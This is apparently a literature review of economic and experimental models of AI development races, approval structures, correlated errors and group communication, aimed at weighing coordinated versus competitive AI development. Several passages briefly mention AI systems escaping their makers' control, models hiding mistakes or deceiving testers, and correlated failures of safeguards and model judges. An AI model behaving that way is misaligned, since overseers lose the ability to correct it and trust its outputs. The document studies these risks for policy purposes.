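In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), the economist Li Gan tries to estimate how much faster competing companies develop AI than they would under a common rule. The model covers the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company chooses what share of its computing power to spend on capability research. A company that spends a higher share gets through the period sooner, but leaves less time for safety knowledge to build up.

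The companies hurry for two reasons. The first is what Gan calls the *hazard externality*. A catastrophe at any company wipes out all of them, but each counts only its own share of the danger its speed adds, which is a third when there are three companies. The second is competition for a commercial prize. Arriving earlier improves a company's odds of leading the market, and in the main version a one-year head start multiplies those odds by 2.5. The industry as a whole gains nothing from this competition, because some company wins the prize however fast they go.

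Gan measures the combined pressure by how much danger a month's delay must remove before a company will accept it. For *N* racing companies, this threshold is *Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π, where *r* is the monthly discount rate, κ measures how strongly a head start improves the odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of the industry's final value. For three companies, the threshold is 8.3% a month, of which 7.5 percentage points come from the contest. If one rule set the same research share for all three, they would jointly accept a month's delay that removed just 0.25%.

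| Arrangement | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of the period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two racing companies | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three racing companies | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five racing companies | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Three companies under a common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
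| Ideal open publication | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

These figures are illustrations, not forecasts. Gan took two of the inputs, the 75% and the 18 months, from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumed that three racing companies would spend half their computing power on research, and set the strength of the contest to produce that result. The row for three racing companies is therefore a starting point, and the other rows depend on it.

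If the starting risk is 25% instead of 75%, a common rule lowers it to about 4%. If the starting risk is below about 12%, no strength of contest reproduces the assumed speed. Gan cites surveys in which AI researchers' median estimates of the chance of catastrophe are 5% to 10%, although those estimates do not assume full-speed development. The direction of the effect seems much more reliable than its size.

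The best common rule in the table would nearly stop capability research for more than five years. The version with a maximum delay of 12 months is closer to what a government might adopt, but it leaves a 47% risk.

Ideal open publication works as well as the common rule because it removes both forces. If every company publishes its capability findings immediately, none can get ahead. Each company's research then advances all of them together, so each weighs the full danger against the time saved. Real publication falls well short of this ideal because companies publish late and keep some research private, which restores the head start. Foreign rivals can also read what they publish. The catastrophe in the model is a loss of control, so the estimate leaves out misuse of the findings by criminals or terrorists.

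Restraint by one company reduces risk much less than a common rule does. If one of the three slows to the rule's pace, the other two cut their research share only from 50% to 35%, and the risk falls to 57%, which is about a quarter of the reduction achieved when the rule binds everyone. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful about a firm that can convincingly commit to going slowly, because in their model its competitors slow down too. In Gan's model, a small act of restraint can make rivals speed up if the prize is small enough.

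Gan applies the model to the White House Accord, which commits companies to safety controls and audits but does not limit their speed. The race would not slow down, because each company would gain as much as before from going faster. Audits could still reduce the risk by getting companies to do more safety work. If every company raised the share of its computing power used for safety from 5% to 25%, the risk would fall from 75% to 54%. It would fall further if the companies did not respond by racing harder, by raising their research share from 50% to 75%. With the same safety share and a common rule on research, the risk would be about 4%. The model does not measure how well the audits work.

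### Releasing too early, or waiting for someone else

*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models release dates instead of research speed. Two companies each have a product that may be unsafe, and each can release it now or test it privately and release it later. An early release shows whether the product is safe, and a company can withdraw an unsafe one after it has done some harm. A company that releases a safe product first keeps the larger share of the market.

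Suppose a safe product earns 1 in each period, there is a 30% chance that a product is unsafe, and an unsafe one costs its maker 2.7. An immediate release then earns an average of 0.7 − 0.3 × 2.7 = −0.11 in the first period. If private tests are perfect, the two companies would earn the most in total by waiting. But suppose the first to release keeps 70% of the market. If the two products' risks are unrelated, the head start is worth about 0.10, and a company releases early only if it expects the other to do so. If the risks have a correlation of 0.5, the head start is worth about 0.12, and both companies release early regardless of what they expect the other to do.

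Similar technology makes the race worse because a head start helps a developer only when both products turn out to be safe, and similar products are more likely to be safe together. This harm from correlated methods is separate from the risk that teams miss the same flaw.

Competition can also make companies wait too long. If their products are very similar and private tests are poor, each would rather watch what happens when the other releases. A merged company would release a product itself to find out. Choi and colleagues treat the waiting as a loss because it lowers the companies' joint profits. But when an unsafe release does serious harm to the public, the public may prefer that companies wait. Their model also fits ordinary product failures better than a loss of control, because nobody may be able to withdraw a system that has escaped its makers.

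A monopoly might also release at the wrong time. Merging two companies removes the rivalry between them, but the merged company would still release too early if it paid for only a small part of the harm to others, unless early release benefited the public enough to compensate.

### When two rivals can slow down together

In the models above, each company chooses its research speed or release plan in advance, but real companies can watch each other and react. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask when two profit-seeking firms would slow down without government intervention. The question became urgent when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for pacing AI development.

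Each firm can change its speed at any time, from 0 to a maximum of 1. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate *g*, which is below 1. A disaster can happen only if the more capable firm exceeds the level that safety knowledge can handle, and it would permanently end both firms' profits. A firm's profits grow with its own capability, at rate α, and shrink with its rival's, at rate β.

The outcome depends on how dangerous racing is:

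- If both firms race instead of pacing, their profits grow faster by (1 − *g*)(α − β). If the risk of disaster is lower than this, racing pays even for the two firms together, and they will not keep to a safe pace.
- A firm that slows down alone gives up more, (1 − *g*)α, because its rival keeps advancing. If the risk is higher than this, slowing down pays even against a rival that always races, so permanent racing is no longer an equilibrium, meaning a situation in which neither firm gains by changing its plan alone.
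- Between the two levels, both racing and pacing are equilibria. Each firm does what it expects the other to do.

With α = 2, β = 1 and *g* = 0.5, the two levels are 0.5 and 1. At a risk of 0.9, both firms would be better off pacing, but they could still get stuck in a race. Faster progress on safety and more patient firms make pacing easier to sustain.

Secrecy makes pacing harder. Suppose each firm sees its rival's progress only after a delay, when the rival deploys a model it has been using internally. A firm can then race in secret and build a lead that it keeps even after the rival finds out and starts racing too. In the middle range of risk, pacing may be sustainable only if the delay is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest shortening the delay by placing outside evaluators, such as the research group METR, inside the firms.

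The model has only two firms, so it can't show what a third or fourth would do. It does show that separate companies can sometimes restrain each other, but only when they fear losing their own profits in a disaster. If executives think the risk is small, even mistakenly, their companies won't restrain each other in this way.

### Should rivals see each other's progress?

In Armstrong's model, developers are safest when they know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. With two teams, μ = 4 and *e* = 0.5, making both teams' capabilities public raises the risk from zero to 12%. Fudenberg and Koh, by contrast, conclude that developers should reveal more.

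Both conclusions can be right because the models describe different situations. Armstrong's teams choose their safety level once. A team that learns a rival is close knows it must cut corners to win, and nobody gets a chance to respond. Fudenberg and Koh's firms keep choosing, so a firm that speeds up can expect its rival to notice and do the same, which discourages it from speeding up. These firms learn whether a rival has kept to a safe pace, whereas Armstrong's teams learn how strong their rivals are.

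Even in a one-shot race, Armstrong's result partly depends on the assumption that the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models a race between two countries in which luck also plays a part. If small leads decide the race, it is more dangerous when the countries know each other's strength than when each knows only its own. If luck matters more, knowing each other's strength makes the race safer, because countries that find out they are far apart compete less. The paper quotes Einstein's later remark that he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb had he known that Germany would fail to build one.

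Emery-Xu and colleagues expect small leads to matter most when a new technology is a version of an existing one. That describes successive frontier models fairly well, which counts in favor of Armstrong's warning. But AI companies repeatedly decide how fast to move, which counts in favor of Fudenberg and Koh. Telling close rivals how close they are seems risky if they have no agreement to slow down. Once they have one, they need to be able to check whether the others are keeping it.

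### What a common rule can do that a merger does

In the first version of Armstrong's model, the number of teams and their enmity affect the risk only through their product, *en*. Five teams with an enmity of 0.2 are therefore as safe as two teams with an enmity of 0.5. Developers can reduce the risk without merging if they trust each other more or share the benefits of success.

In Gan's model, a single company would work at the same research speed as three companies under a common rule, and the risk would be the same, 6%. With *N* = 1, there is no contest and *Nr* becomes *r*, so the single company would accept a month's delay on the same terms as the three. This assumes that the total danger at a given speed doesn't depend on the number of companies. If each company's systems carry their own fixed danger instead, Gan's formulas give a risk of about 4% for one company and 6% for three under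 the rule. A merger would then be safer than a common rule, but the difference is small compared with the 75% risk of an open race.

In Choi and colleagues' model, too, the two companies could get the same result as a merged company by agreeing on a release date, without paying each other.

A merger and a common rule differ mainly in the incentive to cheat. At the pace the common rule sets, another month of delay removes only 0.25% of the danger, but a company deciding for itself would accept the delay only if it removed 8.3%. Each company would gain by secretly speeding up, so a voluntary pledge would fail. A merger removes that incentive among the companies it joins, but not for a project in another country. The case for merging over a common rule therefore depends mostly on whether running one organization is easier than policing several, and none of these models estimates how hard either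 would be.

A government could also change developers' incentives by subsidizing one of them. According to *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023), a large enough subsidy can make a race as safe as the government likes, because the subsidized developer can be careful and still win. The others stay in business but have little chance of catching up. This avoids a formal merger but gives the favored company much of the power that worries opponents of a single project.

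Tan (2025), in *The Suicide Region*, concludes that the race will stop only if the developers themselves bear the losses from ruin, and calculates how much liability that would take. Liability works best for harms that a company could survive and pay for, but the company and the courts might not survive a catastrophe on the scale in these models.

### A known price for safety

In all of these models, developers can make their AI safer by spending more time or money or by accepting a weaker product, and they know roughly how much safer it will be. A team in Armstrong's model can be certain of avoiding disaster by choosing *s* = 1. Fudenberg and Koh's firms know which threshold they must not cross. Polborn's developers don't know where the threshold is, and Choi's companies have imperfect tests, but both know the odds. A lone careful developer in these models can be unlucky, but it never misjudges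 the risk.

Polborn gives a good reason to doubt this. Before the first atomic test, the physicist Arthur Compton was willing to go ahead if the chance of destroying the world was below about three in a million, and the calculated chance was slightly lower. Polborn calls such precision "pure fantasy", since the main uncertainty was whether the physicists were using the right theory. In a later hydrogen bomb test, the explosion was two and a half times as large as the designers had calculated, because they had wrongly treated one ingredient, lithium-7, as nearly inert. Going more slowly would not have prevented that error unless somebody had questioned the assumption. A second team might have done so, but these models mostly ignore that benefit because their extra developers affect how hard everyone races but rarely what anyone knows.

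## Models of error: how research structure affects which mistakes are caught

The bomb designers who misjudged lithium-7 did not know they were wrong. Economists and philosophers of science model this kind of mistake. In their models, nobody knows at the outset which decisions are safe or which theories are true, and everyone sometimes misjudges. Most of these models leave out racing incentives, so the people in them do harm only by being wrong.

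### Reviewers in a row and side by side

*The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1986) compares two ways of organizing people who sometimes reject good projects and accept bad ones. In a *hierarchy*, a project goes ahead only if every level approves it. In a *polyarchy*, any of several people or firms can approve a project on their own, so a project that one firm turns down may still go ahead at another.

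Suppose that a reviewer approves a good project with probability 0.8 and a bad one with probability 0.2, and that reviewers make their mistakes independently. If two reviewers must both approve, a good project gets through with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 and a bad one with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. If either reviewer's approval is enough, the figures are 1 − 0.2² = 0.96 and 1 − 0.8² = 0.36. Five reviewers make the contrast sharper:

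| Who must approve | Good projects that go ahead | Bad projects that go ahead |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 80% | 20% |
| Both of two | 64% | 4% |
| Either of two | 96% | 36% |
| All of five | 33% | 0.03% |
| Any of five | 99.97% | 67% |
| At least three of five | 94% | 6% |
| At least four of five | 74% | 0.7% |

A single AI project is a hierarchy if its developers and then a safety board must approve a model before release. Separate companies that can each release a model form a polyarchy. If five companies were each as likely as these reviewers to approve a bad model, at least one would release it two times out of three.

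With two reviewers, switching from hierarchy to polyarchy raises the approval rates for good and bad proposals by 32 percentage points each. Polyarchy therefore does better whenever the average proposal is worth accepting without review. If nine out of ten proposed releases are good, hierarchy is better once the harm from a bad release is more than nine times the benefit of a good one. Few ordinary software updates are that dangerous, but a model that could help someone build a biological weapon might be.

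Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, hierarchies and polyarchies*, also model committees, asking how large they should be and how much agreement they should require, given that each extra review uses resources. A five-member committee that decides by majority makes fewer mistakes of both kinds than a lone reviewer. But a committee needs authority over everyone who could otherwise act alone. A single project has that authority over its own staff, while separate companies would need a common rule.

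The same numbers apply to bad news inside an organization. If a true warning has to pass through two managers who each forward it with probability 0.8, it reaches leadership 64% of the time. If it can go through either manager separately, it arrives 96% of the time, but more false alarms get through too. A false alarm might delay training by a few days, while a missed warning could do far more harm. A single project would therefore benefit from requiring several approvals for a release but only one for a warning, which is roughly what Hastings-Woodhouse's stop cord and dissent channel achieve.

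Centralization also makes the quality of managers vary more over time, according to *Managerial quality in centralized versus decentralized economic systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1986). A very capable person at the top improves appointments throughout the organization, and a poor one presumably damages them just as widely. The good and bad periods might even out over many years, but a poor leader could still be in charge when the most dangerous model is ready.

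### One optimist among five

Hadshar and Davidson's critic worried that each extra project might build a misaligned system. Errors of judgment alone can create a similar problem. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) considers several well-meaning actors who can each take a step that affects everyone. If each acts on its own estimate of the step's value, the most optimistic one decides for all of them. By the same arithmetic as for misaligned projects, if five companies each have a 5% chance of wrongly judging a dangerous model safe, the chance that at least one releases it is about 23%.

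The more harmful a step is, the less likely each actor is to take it by mistake. In the model, each actor's estimate is the true value plus a random error, and an actor goes ahead if the estimate is positive. If the typical error (the standard deviation) is 1 and the step does harm of 1, each actor has a 16% chance of wrongly going ahead. The chance that at least one does is about 50% with four actors and 58% with five. If the harm is 3, the chance is below 1% even with five actors. The curse is therefore strongest when typical errors are at least as large as the harm itself. This is somewhat reassuring about plainly reckless releases, but much less so about new kinds of AI system, whose dangers experts judge very differently.

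Under one remedy, which needs no communication, an actor who wants to go ahead asks why nobody else has and assumes that its own estimate is probably the highest in the group. In one version of the model, a lone actor should take any step it estimates to be worth more than 0, but with two actors, each should act only if its estimate is above 0.54, and with four, only if it is above 1.

A group can also pool its evidence, hold a vote or give the decision to one member. Bostrom and colleagues illustrate the last option with a norm under which only the tallest person may act. This removes the group's bias toward action, though the tallest person may still be wrong. Merging AI companies under one leadership has much the same effect. In the calculations for five actors, a majority vote did even better, coming close to what perfectly informed actors would achieve. A vote also doesn't require a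 merger if the companies agree to obey the result.

However, a vote among AI companies would exclude anyone who never learned to build frontier AI because they thought it too dangerous, so the remaining voters would lean toward release. Bostrom and colleagues raise this problem in general terms and consider extending the vote to everyone the decision affects.

Vetoes create the opposite bias. If five governments must all approve a step and each independently has a 5% chance of wrongly refusing, a good proposal fails about 23% of the time. Giving every member of an international project a veto would make the project cautious if the veto applied to releases, but reckless if it applied to pauses.

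The main objection to discouraging lone action is that mavericks whom most of their contemporaries opposed were responsible for a lot of progress, as Bostrom and colleagues concede. They discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War although most colleagues with the same access would presumably have voted against it. They reply to the objection that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that the unilateralist's curse may have done good in the past by offsetting excessive deference to authority. The forum essay *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* builds on their concession.

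That second reply has different implications for releases and for warnings. Companies already have commercial reasons to release their models, so the curse adds to an existing bias toward release. An employee who wants to reveal a danger faces pressure to keep quiet, so some unilateralism may be a useful corrective in that case. An earlier version of the paper, *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013), also warns that conformity could strengthen groups that are already powerful, such as a cartel of mafia bosses whom society would rather see fall out with each other.

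### Five attempts at one solution

Extra teams look much more useful when the aim is to discover something. In *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, a study for the US Air Force, Nelson (1959) examines when to pay for several competing designs in the early, cheap stages of development. The case for doing so is clearest when the Air Force wants a large technical advance, nobody knows which design is best, and prototypes cost little compared with the finished system.

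If five independent approaches each have a 20% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. The second approach adds 16 percentage points and the fifth adds only 8, so at some point another attempt is no longer worth the resources it takes. Trying the approaches one after another would give the same 67% chance with fewer attempts, 3.4 on average, because the work can stop at the first success. Running them in parallel mainly saves time, which matters most for AI safety when dangerous capabilities are about to arrive, and less if pacing has already provided that time.

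Parallel research does not require separate owners. The Air Force funded it as a single buyer, and a single AI project could also fund five approaches. But its leaders would have to pay for work they expected to fail. If each research director has a 20% chance of backing an unfashionable idea, the chance that at least one of five directors backs it is 67%, provided they judge independently.

Five directors may well choose the same thing, though. *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios* observes that researchers often know the same open problems and many of the same strategies for attacking them, so solutions are "in the air". Separate AI companies that read the same papers could easily fund versions of the same idea.

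### Which outcomes spread

The unilateralist's curse and the case for parallel research use the same formula. If each of *n* independent projects has probability *p* of producing some outcome, the chance that at least one produces it is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Adding projects therefore makes it more likely both that somebody succeeds and that somebody blunders. Whether extra projects make AI safer depends on whether one project's failure harms everyone and whether one project's success reaches everyone.

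Suppose, as an invented example, that all frontier models share a dangerous flaw. Each research approach has a 20% chance of finding a fix, and a project with the fix is safe. A project without it has a 5% chance of wrongly judging its model safe and releasing it, and a single such release is a global disaster.

| Arrangement | Probability of disaster |
|---|---|
| One project, one approach | 4% |
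| One project, five approaches | 1.6% |
| Five projects, one approach each, fixes kept secret | 18% |
| Five projects, one approach each, fixes shared | 7% |
| Five projects, fixes shared, release only by majority vote | 0.04% |

Five secretive companies do worst because each can cause the disaster, but only the company that finds the fix benefits from it. Sharing cuts the risk by more than half, but the risk is still higher than for a single project that tries all five approaches. The companies become safer than the single project only if they also give up the right to release alone.

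A single project could match the last row if it had a five-member board whose members judged as independently as five companies would. Neither structure therefore has a built-in mathematical advantage. It matters more whether people who share an employer can still think independently, and whether rivals will share their fixes and obey a vote.

### How much researchers should tell each other

Sharing results can also make researchers abandon a good idea too soon. Zollman, in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities*, describes four medical researchers who can use a familiar treatment or a new one. They put the probability that the new treatment is better at 0.33, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.66, so only the last two try it. The new treatment is better, but each experiment has a 40% chance of making it look worse, so the chance that both do is 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16.

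If the four then share their results, their probabilities fall to about 0.18, 0.30, 0.32 and 0.46. Nobody tries the new treatment again, and since using the familiar one provides no evidence about the new one, they never discover their mistake. If the most confident researcher had not heard about the other failure, her probability would have been 0.56 and she would have run another experiment.

Zollman then simulated larger groups. In some, the researchers formed a ring and saw only their two neighbors' results, while in others they all saw each other's results. Researchers in rings found the truth more often, but those in fully connected groups found it faster. Zollman found broadly the same trade-off across all possible networks of three to six researchers.

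By this logic, secrecy between AI companies could have an accidental benefit, because one company's disappointing result with a safety technique would not stop others from working on it. But the only lasting mistake researchers can make in Zollman's model is to give up on a better new method. Failed experiments in the model hurt nobody outside the group, so it applies to the loss of good safety ideas but not to the release of dangerous systems.

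The effect is also fragile. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) reran the simulations with a wider range of settings and found that less communication helped only when the group was small, the data were scarce and the options were hard to tell apart. Zollman had made the two options almost equal, with success rates of 0.5 and 0.501. In groups of ten, with 1,000 trials per researcher in each round, the ring's advantage was under two percentage points when the better option's success rate was 0.51, and it disappeared at 0.525. With 100 researchers and Zollman's original success rates, the ring was right 100% of the time and the connected group 99.12%, but the ring took an average of 1,977 rounds and the connected group 20.

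Research on controlling advanced AI may meet those conditions, since few companies do it at the frontier and the results are often ambiguous. Rosenstock and colleagues caution that nobody knows which real communities the models fit. They also suggest better remedies than withholding data, such as having some researchers stubbornly keep testing an unpopular theory and requiring stronger evidence before dropping one. Hastings-Woodhouse's plan to give each safety agenda its own team would provide that persistence within a single project. Companies with products to sell closely resemble the biased researchers in a model by Holman and Bruner, which Rosenstock and colleagues also cite. In that model, biased researchers try to sway the rest, and more communication helps.

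These results are a reason to limit the conformity that Bostrom and colleagues recommend. They advise researchers to "comply in action, defy in thought", but in Zollman's model researchers learn about a method only by using it. *Conformity in Scientific Networks* (2018) finds that a desire to act like one's neighbors makes people less likely to choose well, with some exceptions. Deferring to the group therefore makes more sense for releases, where one mistake can harm everyone, than for choosing what to study.

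### When everyone makes the same mistake

All these calculations change if people tend to be wrong together. In the middle column below, all the reviewers or approaches share a single outcome half the time and are independent otherwise, which gives a correlation of 0.5.

| Event | Independent | Correlation of 0.5 | Fully correlated |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one of five approaches works (20% each) | 67% | 44% | 20% |
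| At least one of five companies wrongly releases (5% each) | 23% | 14% | 5% |
| A majority of the five wrongly approves a release | 0.1% | 2.6% | 5% |
| Two reviewers both approve a bad project (20% each) | 4% | 12% | 20% |

Correlated errors make parallel research less useful, but they also weaken the unilateralist's curse. They do the most harm to safeguards that fail only when several people are wrong at once. At a correlation of 0.5, the majority vote fails more than twenty times as often as it would with independent voters. If errors were fully correlated, all five arrangements in the invented example would carry the same 4% risk of disaster.

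The errors that AI models share are some evidence of how similar the companies' methods have become. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models shared more errors, even across companies. Coming from the same company raised the agreement by only about two percentage points after adjusting for accuracy, and by about seven on a second leaderboard, so separate ownership seems to have made models' errors only slightly more varied. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also finds that models' mistakes become more similar as their capabilities improve.

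*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models on 568 questions. It suggests that overlapping training data and similar fine-tuning and architectures may be responsible. By a common measure, *n* forecasters whose errors have correlation ρ are equivalent to *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) independent forecasters. At a correlation of 0.78, five models would be equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters.

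That probably overstates the problem. If five perfect forecasters each give a coin a 50% chance of landing heads, all five miss by the same amount in the same direction, so their errors are perfectly correlated although nobody made a mistake. Some wrong answers on a multiple-choice test are more tempting than others, so a baseline that assumes random guessing is too low. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) shows that conclusions about excessive agreement can change drastically depending on the baseline, models and questions a researcher chooses. A shared error on a test also doesn't prove that two companies' safety teams would overlook the same danger.

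The evidence is more directly relevant when companies use models to check research. Kim and colleagues found that a model judging less accurate models overrates them, because it marks their wrong answers correct when it would have made the same mistake. Using many copies of one model helps very little. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), ten copies were equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters, and a market of the ten was slightly less accurate than a single copy.

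Safety techniques can share weaknesses. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) imagine ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, all ten fail together once in ten billion cases. If they are fully correlated, all ten fail together 10% of the time, so nine of the safeguards add nothing. Dung and Mai compared seven real techniques and tentatively concluded that many of the conditions that could defeat one would also defeat others. These include a sudden jump in capabilities and developers' unwillingness to make the sacrifices that safety requires.

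Dung and Mai therefore recommend prioritizing techniques that fail in unusual ways, even if they fail more often. Suppose an existing safeguard fails 10% of the time. Adding one that fails 5% of the time, but always when the first fails too, leaves a 5% risk. Adding one that fails 30% of the time for unrelated reasons leaves a 3% risk. By the same reasoning, a less capable project that trained and tested its models in an unfamiliar way might catch more mistakes than another company that worked like the leaders.

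## Experiments with groups, race players and AI agents

Zollman's simulated researchers give up on a good treatment because Zollman programmed them to react to one another's results in a certain way. Real people may react differently, so experimenters have given puzzles to small groups of volunteers and controlled who could talk to whom. Since 2024 they have also had people play an AI race game for money, then had language models play the same game. Others have organized AI agents into teams and measured how often the teams fail.

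### Who can talk to whom

Leavitt (1949), in *Some effects of certain communication patterns upon group performance*, tested an idea of the MIT psychologist Alex Bavelas on groups of five undergraduates. The five could not see each other and passed messages through slots. Each held a card with several symbols, and the group had to find the one symbol that was on every card. Leavitt blocked some of the slots to create either a *wheel*, in which four people could write only to the fifth, or a *circle*, in which each person could write to two neighbors and nobody was in the middle. Five groups worked in each network, and each group solved fifteen problems.

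The wheel groups soon sent everything to the person at the hub, who found the answer and sent it back. They needed few messages and were well organized. The circle groups were erratic, sent many more messages and never settled on a leader, though their members enjoyed the work more.

*The Impact of Certain Communication Nets Upon Organization and Performance* (Guetzkow and Simon, 1955) repeated the experiment and found that the circle was slow mainly because its members had trouble agreeing on who should do what. Circle groups that settled on an efficient routine worked about as fast as the wheel groups. Having a central member therefore saved a group the work of organizing itself but didn't make it better at the task.

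The psychologist Marvin Shaw then gave groups harder problems that required members to do arithmetic with the information they collected. In a 1964 review of such experiments, Shaw found that centralized networks were faster in 14 of 18 comparisons on simple tasks, but decentralized networks were faster in all 18 comparisons on complex tasks. Shaw's explanation was that the person at the hub becomes overloaded, handling messages and solving the problem at the same time, while the others wait. A small pilot study by Crino, White and Porfert, published in *Simulation*, had a similar result. Participants ran a simulated business by telephone from separate offices, and those connected in a chain did better than those in a wheel.

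In an AI project, halting all training runs resembles Leavitt's task, because the information only has to reach one person who can give the order. Working out whether an odd test result indicates deception is more like Shaw's arithmetic. If every such result went to one small safety board, it could become a bottleneck even if all its members were excellent.

### Searching for a better answer

In these early puzzles, the group already had all the information it needed. Research is more like a search in which people try things, see how well they work and copy whoever is doing best.

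In *Propagation of innovations in networked groups*, Mason, Jones and Goldstone (2008) asked people to guess numbers and showed them their own scores and their neighbors'. Members of a group tended to end up with similar guesses even when a quite different number would have scored equally well. Communication alone can therefore produce the uniformity that leads to correlated errors. *Learning along with others* (Goldstone and colleagues, 2013), a later review of this line of work, found that as good answers get harder to find, groups do better if people see mostly their near neighbors.

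Mason and Watts (2012), in *Collaborative learning in networks*, expected to confirm this and found the opposite. They ran 256 web experiments in which groups of 16 people drilled for oil on a hidden map. Each player could see where three others had drilled and how much they had found, but news reached the whole group in fewer steps in some networks than in others. Groups in the fast networks did better, even though the map had features that were supposed to favor slow ones.

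In 2016 Maxime Derex and Robert Boyd published an experiment in which slower communication did help. Their players combined ingredients into a virtual medicine, and the best recipes required joining the products of two separate lines of development. In fully connected groups, everyone copied the most successful player, so the group abandoned one of the lines. Partly connected groups of the same size kept both lines going and later combined them, producing complex medicines that no fully connected group made.

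Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017) studied judgment instead of invention. They asked 1,360 people, in groups of 40, to estimate quantities such as the number of candies in a picture. People in the networked groups saw the average guess of their contacts and could revise their own guess twice. In decentralized networks, everybody had four contacts. The group's average reliably became more accurate, because people who were far off revised their guesses more than people who were nearly right. In centralized networks, everybody saw the guess of the same central person. The group's average improved if that guess pulled it toward the truth and got worse if it pulled the other way.

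These results conflict much less once the tasks are compared.

| Task | What a good answer takes | What did better |
|---|---|---|
| Find the shared symbol | Bringing all the facts to one person | A central hub |
| Solve arithmetic problems | Thinking as well as collecting facts | No hub |
| Drill for oil | One lucky find that everyone can copy | Fast communication |
| Combine medicines | Two lines of work that both survive until they can be joined | Partial connection |
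| Estimate a quantity | Averaging out individual mistakes | No hub, or a hub who happens to be right |

A find on the oil map was useful to everyone as soon as they heard of it, and copying it did the group little harm. In the medicine task, copying the leader was a good move for each player but kept the group from finding the best recipes. How people copy also matters. *What Makes Groups Successful?*, a release from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, describes research in which well-connected networks did better when members adopted the most common solution, while less connected ones did better when members copied the best performer. Copying the best performer spreads one answer very quickly, so the group needs some delay to preserve alternatives.

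AI safety work contains both kinds of task. If one company discovers that a common training method teaches models to hide their mistakes, the discovery resembles a good oil well, and every other company should hear of it at once. Competing approaches to alignment may be more like the medicines, since nobody knows which of them will have to be combined. This supports sharing warnings quickly while letting teams persist with different methods. It gives little support to secrecy, because Derex and Boyd's successful groups were only partly separated and could not have combined their two lines of work without some contact.

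Centralization can also help a search. *The benefits of network centralization for collective intelligence in exploration:exploitation problems* reports gains from centralized networks on problems that require exploring, but only when information flows both ways along each connection. The gains did not appear when links between the core and the edge ran one way, as they typically do in online networks that nobody designed. A project whose leaders send out instructions without hearing what their teams have tried would probably lose this benefit.

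### Playing an AI race for money

Everyone in the puzzle groups could gain from a colleague's success, but Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) made the players rivals in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 finished, and matched them in pairs. Each player ran a company in a technology race and chose in every round between Safe development, which moved the company forward 1 step, and Unsafe development, which moved it 1.5 steps.

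Choosing Unsafe also earned a player more points in each round. If both players chose Safe, they earned 1 point each, and if both chose Unsafe, they earned 2 each. If their choices differed, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 points and the Safe player 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20% chance of ending after the fifth and each later round. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

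At the end of the race, only a winner or a player who tied could suffer a setback and lose all their points from the race. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which that player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the treatment.

Under these rules, players can gain by being slightly less careful than their rival. Suppose the race lasts nine rounds, the average length, and the maximum risk is 90%. Two players who always choose Safe will tie and get 59 points each. If one of them chooses Unsafe once, that player has a 10% risk of losing everything but otherwise wins the whole prize, and can expect about 99 points. But if both always choose Unsafe, they can expect only about 7 points each.

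After the first round, players chose Unsafe 64.0% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, 55.8% when it was 60% and 56.4% when it was 90%. Before collecting any data, Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that players would be more careful at 90% than at 60%, and that players' attitudes to risk would affect how often they chose Unsafe. The results supported neither prediction. The researchers added the 10% treatment later, after seeing that people were not behaving as their model predicted.

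Fernández Domingos and Han's main findings come from analyzing how the players interacted, and they stress that this part of the analysis was exploratory, not planned in advance. The clearest pattern was that players imitated their rivals. In a statistical model that also accounted for the players' positions and first moves, the odds of a player choosing Unsafe were about 2.3 times as high if the rival had just chosen it.

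The evidence for the finding in the title, that falling behind makes people take risks, is weaker. In the most detailed model, players who were behind were more likely to choose Unsafe if both players had chosen Safe in the previous round. That effect is barely significant (p = 0.048), and it loses significance if the model leaves out the players' first moves (p = 0.113). But among players who had themselves just chosen Unsafe, those who were ahead were estimated to be slightly more likely to choose it again. Fernández Domingos and Han also warn that the results do not establish cause and effect, because every choice depended on the whole history of the race.

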